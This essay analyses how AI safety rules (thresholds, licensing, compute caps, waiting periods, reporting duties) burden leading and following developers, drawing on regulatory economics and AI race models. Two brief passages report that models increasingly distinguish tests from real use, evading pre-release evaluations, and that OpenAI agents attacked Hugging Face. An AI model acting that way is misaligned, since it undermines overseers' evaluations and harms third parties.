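# How AI safety rules affect leaders and followers

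## Leaders, followers and the rules in dispute

AI safety rules are duties that governments place on developers of advanced artificial intelligence, or that developers take on themselves, to keep their models from causing serious harm. They range from publishing test results to waiting for official permission before a release. Most were still voluntary in February 2026, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. A few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of them into law. Such rules seldom burden all developers equally. Some critics say they protect large AI companies from small ones, while others say they restrain whoever is ahead and let rivals catch up.

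David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, makes both complaints. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks accuses Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, of seeking regulatory capture, in which firms control the rules or regulator meant to restrain them. On this account, Anthropic plays on fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, which drives out start-ups. Sacks also argues that an AI regulator, "a DMV for AI" (after the American offices that license drivers), would delay models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same limits. These claims are compatible because they concern different rivals. The same agency could protect Anthropic from American start-ups while putting it at a disadvantage against Chinese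 competitors.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could produce an oligopoly, as Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar charge against Amodei. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models take business from them. (A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed or proprietary one stays on its developer's computers.) A sponsor's motives do not determine whether a rule shuts out small firms, and even a rule proposed in good faith can do so.

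On the other side, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. Leavy (2026) makes the same objection in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think that Johnson and Amodei both want to contain China.

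Amodei responds to the capture charge by saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the companies at the frontier (those with the most capable AI models) and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. If that is accurate, it partly answers the first complaint but concedes part of the second, because such rules do slow whoever is in front. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently in front.

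### How both complaints can hold

The claims that AI safety rules favor leading companies and that they hold those companies back can both be true, most simply if they are about different rules. A duty to write safety reports takes roughly the same staff work whether a company has ten thousand customers or a billion, so it burdens the small company more. Kahn grants this but compares it to restaurants: big chains probably find food-safety law easier to comply with than family businesses do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. A rule can therefore burden small companies more without closing the market to them. A ban on training anything stronger than today's best model doesn't restrict a start-up for now, because the start-up is nowhere near the limit, but it immediately stops the leading company from training a stronger model.

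They can also describe one rule at different times. Many rules depend on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a fixed number of FLOP, and only the leading company trains models that large. In its first year, the law burdens only the leader. Other developers' training runs later pass the threshold, and eventually a newcomer's does too. By then the leader has a compliance department and years of practice with the regulator, so critics who worry about small firms now have a case, even though the law has not changed.

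### The developers in late 2026

Much of the dispute comes from treating large developers and leading developers as the same. A leader is the developer, or country, with the most capable models at a given time. An incumbent is an established firm with large revenue, whether or not its models are the best. Anthropic is now both. Kahn reported in August that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Amazon is an incumbent but not a leader. By December, its best open-weight model, Ergo, had only matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about six months earlier. A rule that applies to firms above a certain revenue covers Amazon, but one that applies only to the most capable model does not.

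Followers and entrants differ in a similar way. A follower already builds advanced models but is behind the leader. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, is an example. An entrant does not build advanced models yet but might start. Fireworks, an American company that runs other developers' open-weight models for paying customers, would be an entrant if it began to train its own advanced models. It has enough business to support an attempt. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts its traffic at over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March. Slowing the leader helps Moonshot, at least at first sight, but does little for Fireworks, whose difficulty would be the cost of starting.

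Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in AI. Cloutier and colleagues describe an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" in the market for AI services, which now has to compete with open models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures on how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. It compares models on an index that combines many tests, and measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight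 model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. A model's lag grows by a day every day until its developer releases a better one, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B started out 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in 2026.

Other estimates differ because they measure other things:

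- On skills useful for cyberattack and defence, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it where closed models had stood six to seven months before.
- Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
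- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the difference as a score, around 3 percent, the lowest on record. On Raschka's index the best Chinese open-weight model is about 8 percent below the top.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could widen to as much as nine months, under pressure from export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

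Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a follower learn cheaply what the leader learned at great expense. This complicates the complaint that safety rules help China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a research group that forecasts AI progress, argues that a domestic slowdown would slow Chinese developers as well, since they would have weaker American models to distil from and less worth stealing. The argument is strongest for developers that rely on distillation, because they cannot easily overtake the models they learn from. Developers with good research of their own can keep advancing when the leader stops.

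### The kinds of rule

Six kinds of rule recur in the debate, and real proposals often combine several.

- A threshold is a level of compute, revenue or capability above which some other rule applies. Lawmakers can fix it as a number or set it as a fraction of the largest current model, in which case it rises as the frontier does.
- Compute reporting obliges a developer to tell an authority or the public how much compute it uses and for what. It restricts nothing directly, although it reveals things that competitors would like to know.
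- Mandatory evaluation makes a developer test its models for dangerous abilities, or let outsiders do so. Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the US government require tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).
- Licensing forbids a developer to train or release a model without official permission beforehand. This is the rule that Sacks's remark about queues fits best, because the developer has to stand still until an official decides.
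- A compute cap limits what a developer may spend on making its models more capable, either as an amount or as a share of its total. In one version from the AI Futures Project, companies would devote at least 70 percent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent for improving capabilities.
- A waiting period is a time during which a developer may not use a new model to help build its successors.

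California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic has also imposed a mild waiting period on itself. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the period could lengthen over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks two weeks is hopelessly short. The AI Futures Project's best guess for a comparable legal rule is that companies should use only models at least nine months old, a wait about twenty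 times as long as Anthropic's.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluations before release can miss dangerous abilities. This problem affects every rule that relies on evaluations. A licence based on them, for example, may delay a developer without making its model any safer.

### What counts as keeping one's place

Relative position is how far one developer is ahead of another, and there are at least four ways to measure it. The most familiar is months of lead, which Raschka's comparison uses. Compute measures the resources a developer has for making progress, and research speed measures how fast it turns those resources into better models. Market share is the measure that matters to investors. A position-neutral rule leaves relative position roughly unchanged on one stated measure. Few rules could do so on all four.

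A cap on research compute can preserve a leader's relative advantage in both compute and research speed if it limits every laboratory to the same share of its total compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart may do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speed advantage is smaller because researchers cannot run all their work in parallel; 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5. If the leader has 350 units of compute and the follower has 100, a rule that allows each to use a fifth of its total for improving its models leaves them with 70 and 20 units for that work. The ratio is still 3.5, and if Parrack's relation holds at the smaller scale, the leader's research is still 1.9 times as fast.

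A rule that slows both companies equally still lengthens the leader's lead in months. If both improve at half their former pace, the follower needs six months to cover a difference in capability that used to take it three. Measured by Raschka's method, the lead would eventually double, even though the gap in capability had not changed.

If the cap is instead the same absolute amount for both companies, say 100 units of research spending, the follower can match the leader and the advantage in research speed disappears. However, the leader has 250 units left to serve customers, and the follower has none if it spends up to the limit. The leader could therefore lose its technical edge but gain market share.

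How a delay affects a developer's lead depends on whether one counts public or private models. If an American licensing office had held Claude Fable 5.1 back for 60 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have come out 4 days behind instead of 64, assuming that no other proprietary model had reached Kimi's score in the meantime and that Moonshot had still published on the same date. Nothing need have changed inside Anthropic, since its researchers could have used the finished model throughout the review. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach these scores privately before they release anything. Under Anthropic's own waiting period, by contrast, customers can use the new model at once, but the company must wait two weeks before using it for research on the next one.

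A duty to publish safety reports would hardly show in any of these figures, because it takes almost no compute and delays no training run. The paperwork may deter new firms from starting, but market shares wouldn't show this because they only cover firms that exist.

How people measure the lead therefore shapes much of the argument. Parrack thinks the United States can tolerate pacing, deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, because its real advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, while its lead in research is only a few months. Someone who looks only at the research lead will find the same policy alarming. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, held that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice either "commercial advantage" or the American lead. But a rule could preserve one and lose the other, because commercial advantage is relative to other companies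 and the American lead is relative to other countries.

Even a rule that was neutral on every measure would not seem fair to everyone, because preserving relative positions keeps the leader first. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. The neutrality that an American negotiator offers may therefore be China's main reason to refuse.

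## Economic theory: how one rule costs rivals different amounts

In economic theory, the same rule can burden some developers far more than others for four reasons. A compliance cost that is the same for every firm weighs most on small ones. A delay does the most harm to the developer that would have been first. A threshold exempts the firms below it, so only those above it have to comply. Safety work also spills over to other developers, who can reuse a published test or method without paying to develop it.

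### Fixed compliance costs

Suppose a law requires each developer to write a safety framework, run a set of tests and hire an auditor, and that this costs $5 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 1% for one with $500 million, and 25% for one with $20 million. If each company keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, the law turns the smallest company's $4 million profit into a $1 million loss, while the largest company's profit falls from $10 billion to $9.995 billion.

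Economists call such a cost fixed because it does not grow with output. It gives a firm that stays in business little reason to raise prices, since serving one more customer costs the same as before. But it does affect whether a firm enters the market or stays in it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same lesson from European privacy law, where uniform duties fell hardest on small firms.

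Five million dollars is probably too much for paperwork alone. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models how long a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act as then drafted. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $150 an hour, the first year would cost between $160,000 and $420,000, or at most about 2% of revenue for the $20 million company. These figures deserve little trust, since AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable".

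Technical work can cost much more. The evaluator METR used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models during six days of investigating OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free, which a small company might not have been able to do. Some safety costs grow with a company's size. TNW also reports that OpenAI uses 20% of its compute to monitor its own systems, and a rule requiring every company to use a fixed share would not favour large companies over small ones.

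Revenue is also a poor measure of the burden on a new frontier developer, which relies on investors' money at first. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) estimates that a single training programme for a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A $5 million duty adds less than 2% to the cost of a $300 million programme, so the cost of compute keeps out far more entrants than the cost of compliance does. The duty matters more to companies that adapt other developers' models, because they can start with much less money. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high compliance costs could keep these companies out of the market or force them to leave.

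### Exemptions and the jump at the line

Lawmakers can protect small firms by exempting everyone up to a certain revenue. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both draw a line at $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) sets out. With an exemption at that level, the $5 million duty would take these shares of revenue:

| Annual revenue | Duty on every firm | Duty only above $500 million |
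|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 0 |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The heaviest burden on any firm falls from 25% to 1%, and it shifts from the smallest firm to one that has just crossed the threshold. The largest firm pays what it would have paid anyway, but it no longer gains from a rule that hurts its small competitors more.

The exemption also makes costs jump at the threshold. If a firm keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, growing from $500 million to $501 million earns it another $200,000 but subjects it to a duty that costs $5 million. It has to reach $525 million to be as well off as it was at $500 million. Some firms might limit their sales to stay below the threshold. They could not avoid California's threshold by splitting in two, because the state adds up the revenue of affiliated companies over the previous calendar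 year, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*.

Developers below the line also have some compliance costs. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that all frontier developers in California, large or not, must provide a transparency report before releasing a new model. If these reports made up $1 million of the $5 million, a frontier developer with $20 million in revenue would spend 5% of its revenue on them, and the jump in cost at the line would shrink to $4 million.

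An exemption can save an entrant money and also help it outperform the incumbent. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent and an entrant that each divide their training data between examples that improve performance and examples that improve safety. The incumbent faces more scrutiny, so it must meet a stricter safety standard. If it uses a quarter of its examples for safety, then even with unlimited data its model ends up a quarter of the way from the best-performing model to the safest one. An entrant with a laxer standard therefore needs only a finite amount of data to outperform it.

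With settings based on real language models, the amount of data the entrant needs at first grows in proportion to the incumbent's data. Later it grows only as the 0.75 power, so when the incumbent's data increases sixteenfold, the entrant needs eight times as much. Eventually it stops growing. The entrant's advantage shrinks as the two safety standards move closer together. But the entrant is in the market because its model is less safe, which is a problem for anyone who supports exemptions because they help competition. The analysis also treats data as the scarce resource, whereas a frontier entrant first needs compute.

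### Why delay costs the leader more

Suppose the leader finishes a model three months before anyone can match it, and earns an extra $300 million in profit for each month that its model is the best on sale. If a regulator delays the release by a month while rivals keep to their schedules, the leader's advantage shrinks to two months and it loses $300 million, sixty times the cost of the $5 million duty. A follower whose new model only matches what customers can already buy has no lead to shorten, so the same delay costs it a month of sales in a crowded part of the market, where profits are thinner.

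How much the leader loses depends on whether its rivals also have to wait. If the regulator holds every new model for a month, the leader and the follower both release a month late, so the leader keeps its three-month lead and earns much the same extra profit a month later. It loses the full $300 million only if the follower does not have to wait, for example because it is abroad or below a threshold.

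Requiring every company to wait for the same safety tests may even help a careful leader. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that companies feel pressure to skip safety steps when competitors skip them and reach the market first. Under a shared requirement, competitors could no longer gain time by skipping the tests.

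A delay can hurt a new entrant more than the leader, even if it hurts other followers less. A start-up with one product must keep paying for staff and computers while an official reviews that product. If it has $12 million in the bank and spends $3 million a month, a four-month review uses up all its money. The leader loses more money over the same four months but stays in business.

### Safety work that others can reuse

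If the leader spends $5 million developing a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and then publishes it, a follower may be able to run the test for $500,000. For a follower with $20 million in revenue, the cost of compliance drops from 25% of revenue to 2.5%. Such spillovers partly offset the disadvantage that fixed costs create for small firms.

The leader pays for the invention but gets only part of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) identifies this combination of high initial costs and large spillovers as a reason companies spend too little on safety research. A duty to publish could make the problem worse, since a developer that expects to give its methods away has less reason to invent them. A duty to carry out the tests has the opposite effect.

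Published safety work saves followers only part of the cost, because they still have to run the tests on their own models, and a published test may not suit a model built differently. How much the leader loses depends on what it publishes. A test for biological risk does little to make a follower's model more capable, but a training method might. For example, training on human feedback, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, also makes them better at following ordinary ones.

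### Why an industry might want regulation

Companies sometimes ask for rules that will cost them money. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. An industry can seek direct subsidies, control over who may enter the market, measures against substitute products, or official price-fixing. Stigler thought control over entry was often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. American oil refiners, for example, obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, though a cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to them.

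One of Stigler's examples is limits on the weight of trucks, which appear to have a technical purpose because heavy trucks can damage roads. Every American state had such limits in the early 1930s. Stigler found that they were looser where farms had more trucks and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it linked two or more stations and so competed with the railway. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if legislators cared about the roads, so the same law can result from a wish to protect roads or a wish to protect railways.

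Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the theory does not predict that the largest firms always win. The oil quotas favoured small firms, giving the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest 3.8%. An exemption for AI developers below $500 million fits this pattern better than it fits a plot by the leaders.

*George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A retrospective in ProMarket argues that the article's most famous line claims too much. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute view that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still help large firms, because they can bear its costs more easily.

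### When a firm gains from a rule that raises its own costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when such a rule benefits a dominant firm. In their model, the dominant firm sets the market price, a fringe of small competitors accepts it, and the dominant firm meets the demand the fringe leaves over. If a rule raises the fringe's costs, the fringe produces less and the dominant firm can charge more. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost does.

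The price rise depends on how easily customers and competitors respond. Let *r* be the increase in the competitors' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Let *s* be the dominant firm's market share, *e* the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and *f* the percentage by which the fringe's output rises when it gets a 1% higher price. In Salop and Scheffman's model, for a small change, the dominant firm gains if

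increase in its own average cost < *r* ÷ (1 + *e* ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *f*)).

If the dominant firm has half the market, *e* = 1 and *f* = 2, the right-hand side is half of *r*. A rule that adds a dollar to the competitors' marginal cost then raises the price by 50 cents, and the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than 50 cents to its own average cost. If customers are more willing to do without the product, with *e* = 3, the limit falls to 25 cents.

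The formula concerns marginal costs, but a reporting duty is mostly a fixed cost. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak (2015) show that a firm can profit from backing a rule that raises its own fixed costs as much as everyone else's, provided that the rule drives out a competitor. Suppose each firm earns $36 million before fixed costs if there are four firms, $56 million if there are three, and $100 million if there are two. With fixed costs of $40 million, three firms can survive, and each makes $16 million. A new duty of $17 million raises each firm's fixed costs to $57 million, which is more than the $56 million it earns. One firm leaves, and the other two make $43 million each.

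### Does frontier AI meet the condition?

A $5 million reporting duty that covered everyone would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue almost nothing, and a price rise of 0.01% would pay for it. But prices would not be expected to rise unless a competitor left or an entrant gave up. Driving out one company with $20 million in revenue would not recover the cost of the duty. Even if the leader won all its customers, it would gain only $4 million in profit at a 20% margin. Keeping out a start-up that would have become a major competitor would be worth much more, although nobody knows in advance which start-up that would be. Sacks's charge against Anthropic is most plausible as a claim about keeping out future competitors of this kind.

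The competitors that most affect Anthropic's prices are OpenAI and Google, which can also easily afford $5 million, and the developers of open-weight models. Many of those developers are in China, where an American regulator may not be able to make them pay. An exemption below $500 million weakens the case further, because the rule then raises the leader's costs but not small competitors'.

A duty to spend a fifth of all compute on monitoring would raise marginal costs. If every developer needed the same compute to answer a question, the duty would add the same amount to the leader's average cost and its competitors' marginal costs. Unless customers bought the same amount at any price, the price would rise by less than that, and the leader would be worse off. With the 50-cent figures above, the leader would gain only if the duty raised its competitors' costs by more than twice as much as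 its own, which could happen if their systems were much less efficient.

Developers also can't easily charge more when customers can switch to an open-weight model about three months behind. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that competition may leave most of AI's economic value with users instead of developers. Ordinary reporting duties therefore probably fail Salop and Scheffman's test at the frontier. An expensive licence required of everyone could pass Hviid and Olczak's test if some competitors were already close to leaving the market.

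### Safety spending by a provider and its customers

A rule can also shift costs between a model's developer and the businesses that build on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice from the chatbot, cost the firms money. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

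Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. With four firms and products that are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in one firm's costs is worth twice as much to that firm as to the industry. As with published safety research, the provider may spend too little, because its training benefits every firm but bargaining gives it only part of the gain.

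Suppose each firm wants the equivalent of 100 units of safety data. If the provider's training supplies 60, each firm adds 40. If a rule makes the provider supply 80, each firm adds only 20, and the total stays at 100. If the rule requires 120, the firms add nothing and the total rises to 120. Even the 80-unit rule can increase the industry's profit, because the provider does once what each firm would have done separately. A minimum standard for the firms' finished products does not reduce the provider's spending and may increase it.

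Strict rules reduce profits. If the standard for the provider is high enough, the provider loses money and leaves the market. If the standard for finished products is too high, the firms that make them may stop using the model. A competing provider or an open-weight alternative lowers the fees the provider can charge, so a given rule would bring the provider closer to leaving.

In Tsoy's model, if a regulator moves part of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees, and everyone's profits and safety spending stay the same.

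Tsoy's assumptions limit what the economic model can show about leaders and followers. The firms are identical, so it cannot show a rule hurting a small firm more than a large one. The main version has only one provider, so its exit removes the market's AI model rather than a leader's rival. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and that access to the AI model does not let one firm drive out the others. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks.

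Other assumptions can reverse the effect on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one provider and the specialists who adapt its technology. It finds that a weak standard for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe, because the provider cuts its own safety spending, knowing that the specialists must make up the difference. This often benefits the provider at the specialists' expense, even if no rival leaves the market. Suitable standards for both can make the product safer and benefit both, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Tsoy, who models competition between the firms and treats safety costs differently, does not find the backfiring effect.

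## Race models: when unequal effects block an agreement

A developer willing to pay $5 million for a safer industry may still refuse a rule that would make it lose first place. Race models are simplified mathematical models of this choice. In them, rivals compete to be the first to build a powerful technology. Each can go faster by taking less care, but carelessness can cause a disaster that hurts them all. They would all gain if they agreed to take more care, but if the agreement slows one of them more than the others, that one may prefer to keep racing.

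### Trading safety for speed

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability matters more than reducing safety, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions.

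A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is short when every team knows every capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore holds back as long as *s* is no more than Δ ÷ *e*, and the leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it back:

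leader's safety = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A rule that slows only the leader and halves its lead raises that chance to 75%.

If a rule makes every team take full precautions, each gives up the same one point for safety, so the most capable team still wins and the danger disappears. The leader's payoff rises from 0.5 to 1 and the second team's from 0.1 to 0.2. These results depend on precautions slowing every team equally. If they slow small developers more than large ones, the same rule can change who wins a close race.

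The risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. When *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

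Compute reporting shows rivals how close they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that this information can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, public information is safer than private information in their model unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance almost settles who wins. Armstrong and colleagues model the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins. The case against reporting is therefore weaker if second place is still worth having or if a state with a small lead can easily lose.

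### How followers respond to a gap

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time between two states that gain knowledge of a technology at random moments. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait to learn more. Only a state at the third of three knowledge levels can deploy without risk. Before that, choosing a more powerful version raises both a state's chance of winning and the risk of a disaster.

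A follower that is very far behind waits, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. A closer follower that badly wants to avoid losing deploys before the technology is safe. If it then catches up, it becomes more careful, since it can get the same performance at less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have little reason to cheat and those far behind give up, but a runner moderately behind can win only by taking a shortcut.

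Whether the follower deploys early depends roughly on enmity multiplied by the chance that its weaker technology works. A gap is more dangerous than a tie when this product is high, but less dangerous when it is moderate. When it is very low, neither state deploys early. A rule that slows only the leader could therefore lead a follower that had given up to compete recklessly, or let a reckless follower catch up and become more cautious.

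Safety improvements can backfire in this model too. In one example, with enmity of 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version they could build when each attempt has a 21% chance of disaster. If safety research lowers that chance to 16%, they deploy it at every stage and the overall risk rises. This is less likely at higher enmity, because the states already use their riskiest technology.

Price is another way for a policy to affect rivals unequally. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The "safety tax" is the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one. In their model,

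performance = *B* × (performance compute)^*β*

odds of avoiding a disaster = *A* × (safety compute)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

where *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *θ* how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance.

If the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only when *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β*. Suppose *α* = *β* = 0.5 and a developer has a 20% chance of causing a disaster (odds of 4 to 1 against). If it doubles both kinds of compute, that chance rises to 26% when *θ* = 2 but falls to 17% when *θ* = 0.5. A tax on everyone's compute would improve safety in the first case and reduce it in the second.

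Jensen and colleagues then lower the price for one developer only. A huge subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer has no need to hurry. A small subsidy can increase the risk. If one developer is twice as productive as the other and the safety tax is fairly high, halving the price for the stronger developer does more good than halving it for the weaker one, because helping the weaker one intensifies the race. At still higher safety taxes, it is best to subsidise neither. If the tax is low and either developer could cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker one.

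Even helping the more careful developer can backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of this work, concludes that price changes alone are not especially promising and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better.

### When regulation goes too far

Some risks may be worth taking, and a strict rule against them then does harm. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) look for the point at which a strict rule becomes harmful. The developers in their model tend to copy whichever strategy has had the highest payoff, rather than calculating an equilibrium. A careful developer pays for safety and moves at speed 1. A careless one pays nothing and moves at speed *s*, but loses everything with probability *p*.

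In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless developers also share it and reach it *s* times sooner, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers are better off all being careful when (1 − *p*) × *s* is less than 1, or equivalently when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Carelessness still spreads at values of *p* well above that threshold, because a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Carefulness prevails only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

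If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. At risks between these limits, developers choose carelessness although they would all do better with care, so a safety rule helps. Above 78%, they are careful without a rule. Below 33%, a rule lowers their average payoff by slowing them down. That payoff excludes harm to the public, and counting this harm would justify regulation at lower risks. In long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize, careful strategies do better, and Han and colleagues find that policy may need to encourage risk-taking.

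In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), careful developers can slow careless ones down by giving up some of their own speed. This can make the middle range safer, but it also suppresses useful risk-taking below it. Rewards that speed up careful developers avoid this problem. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) instead proposes punishing only developers that break a promise to act safely.

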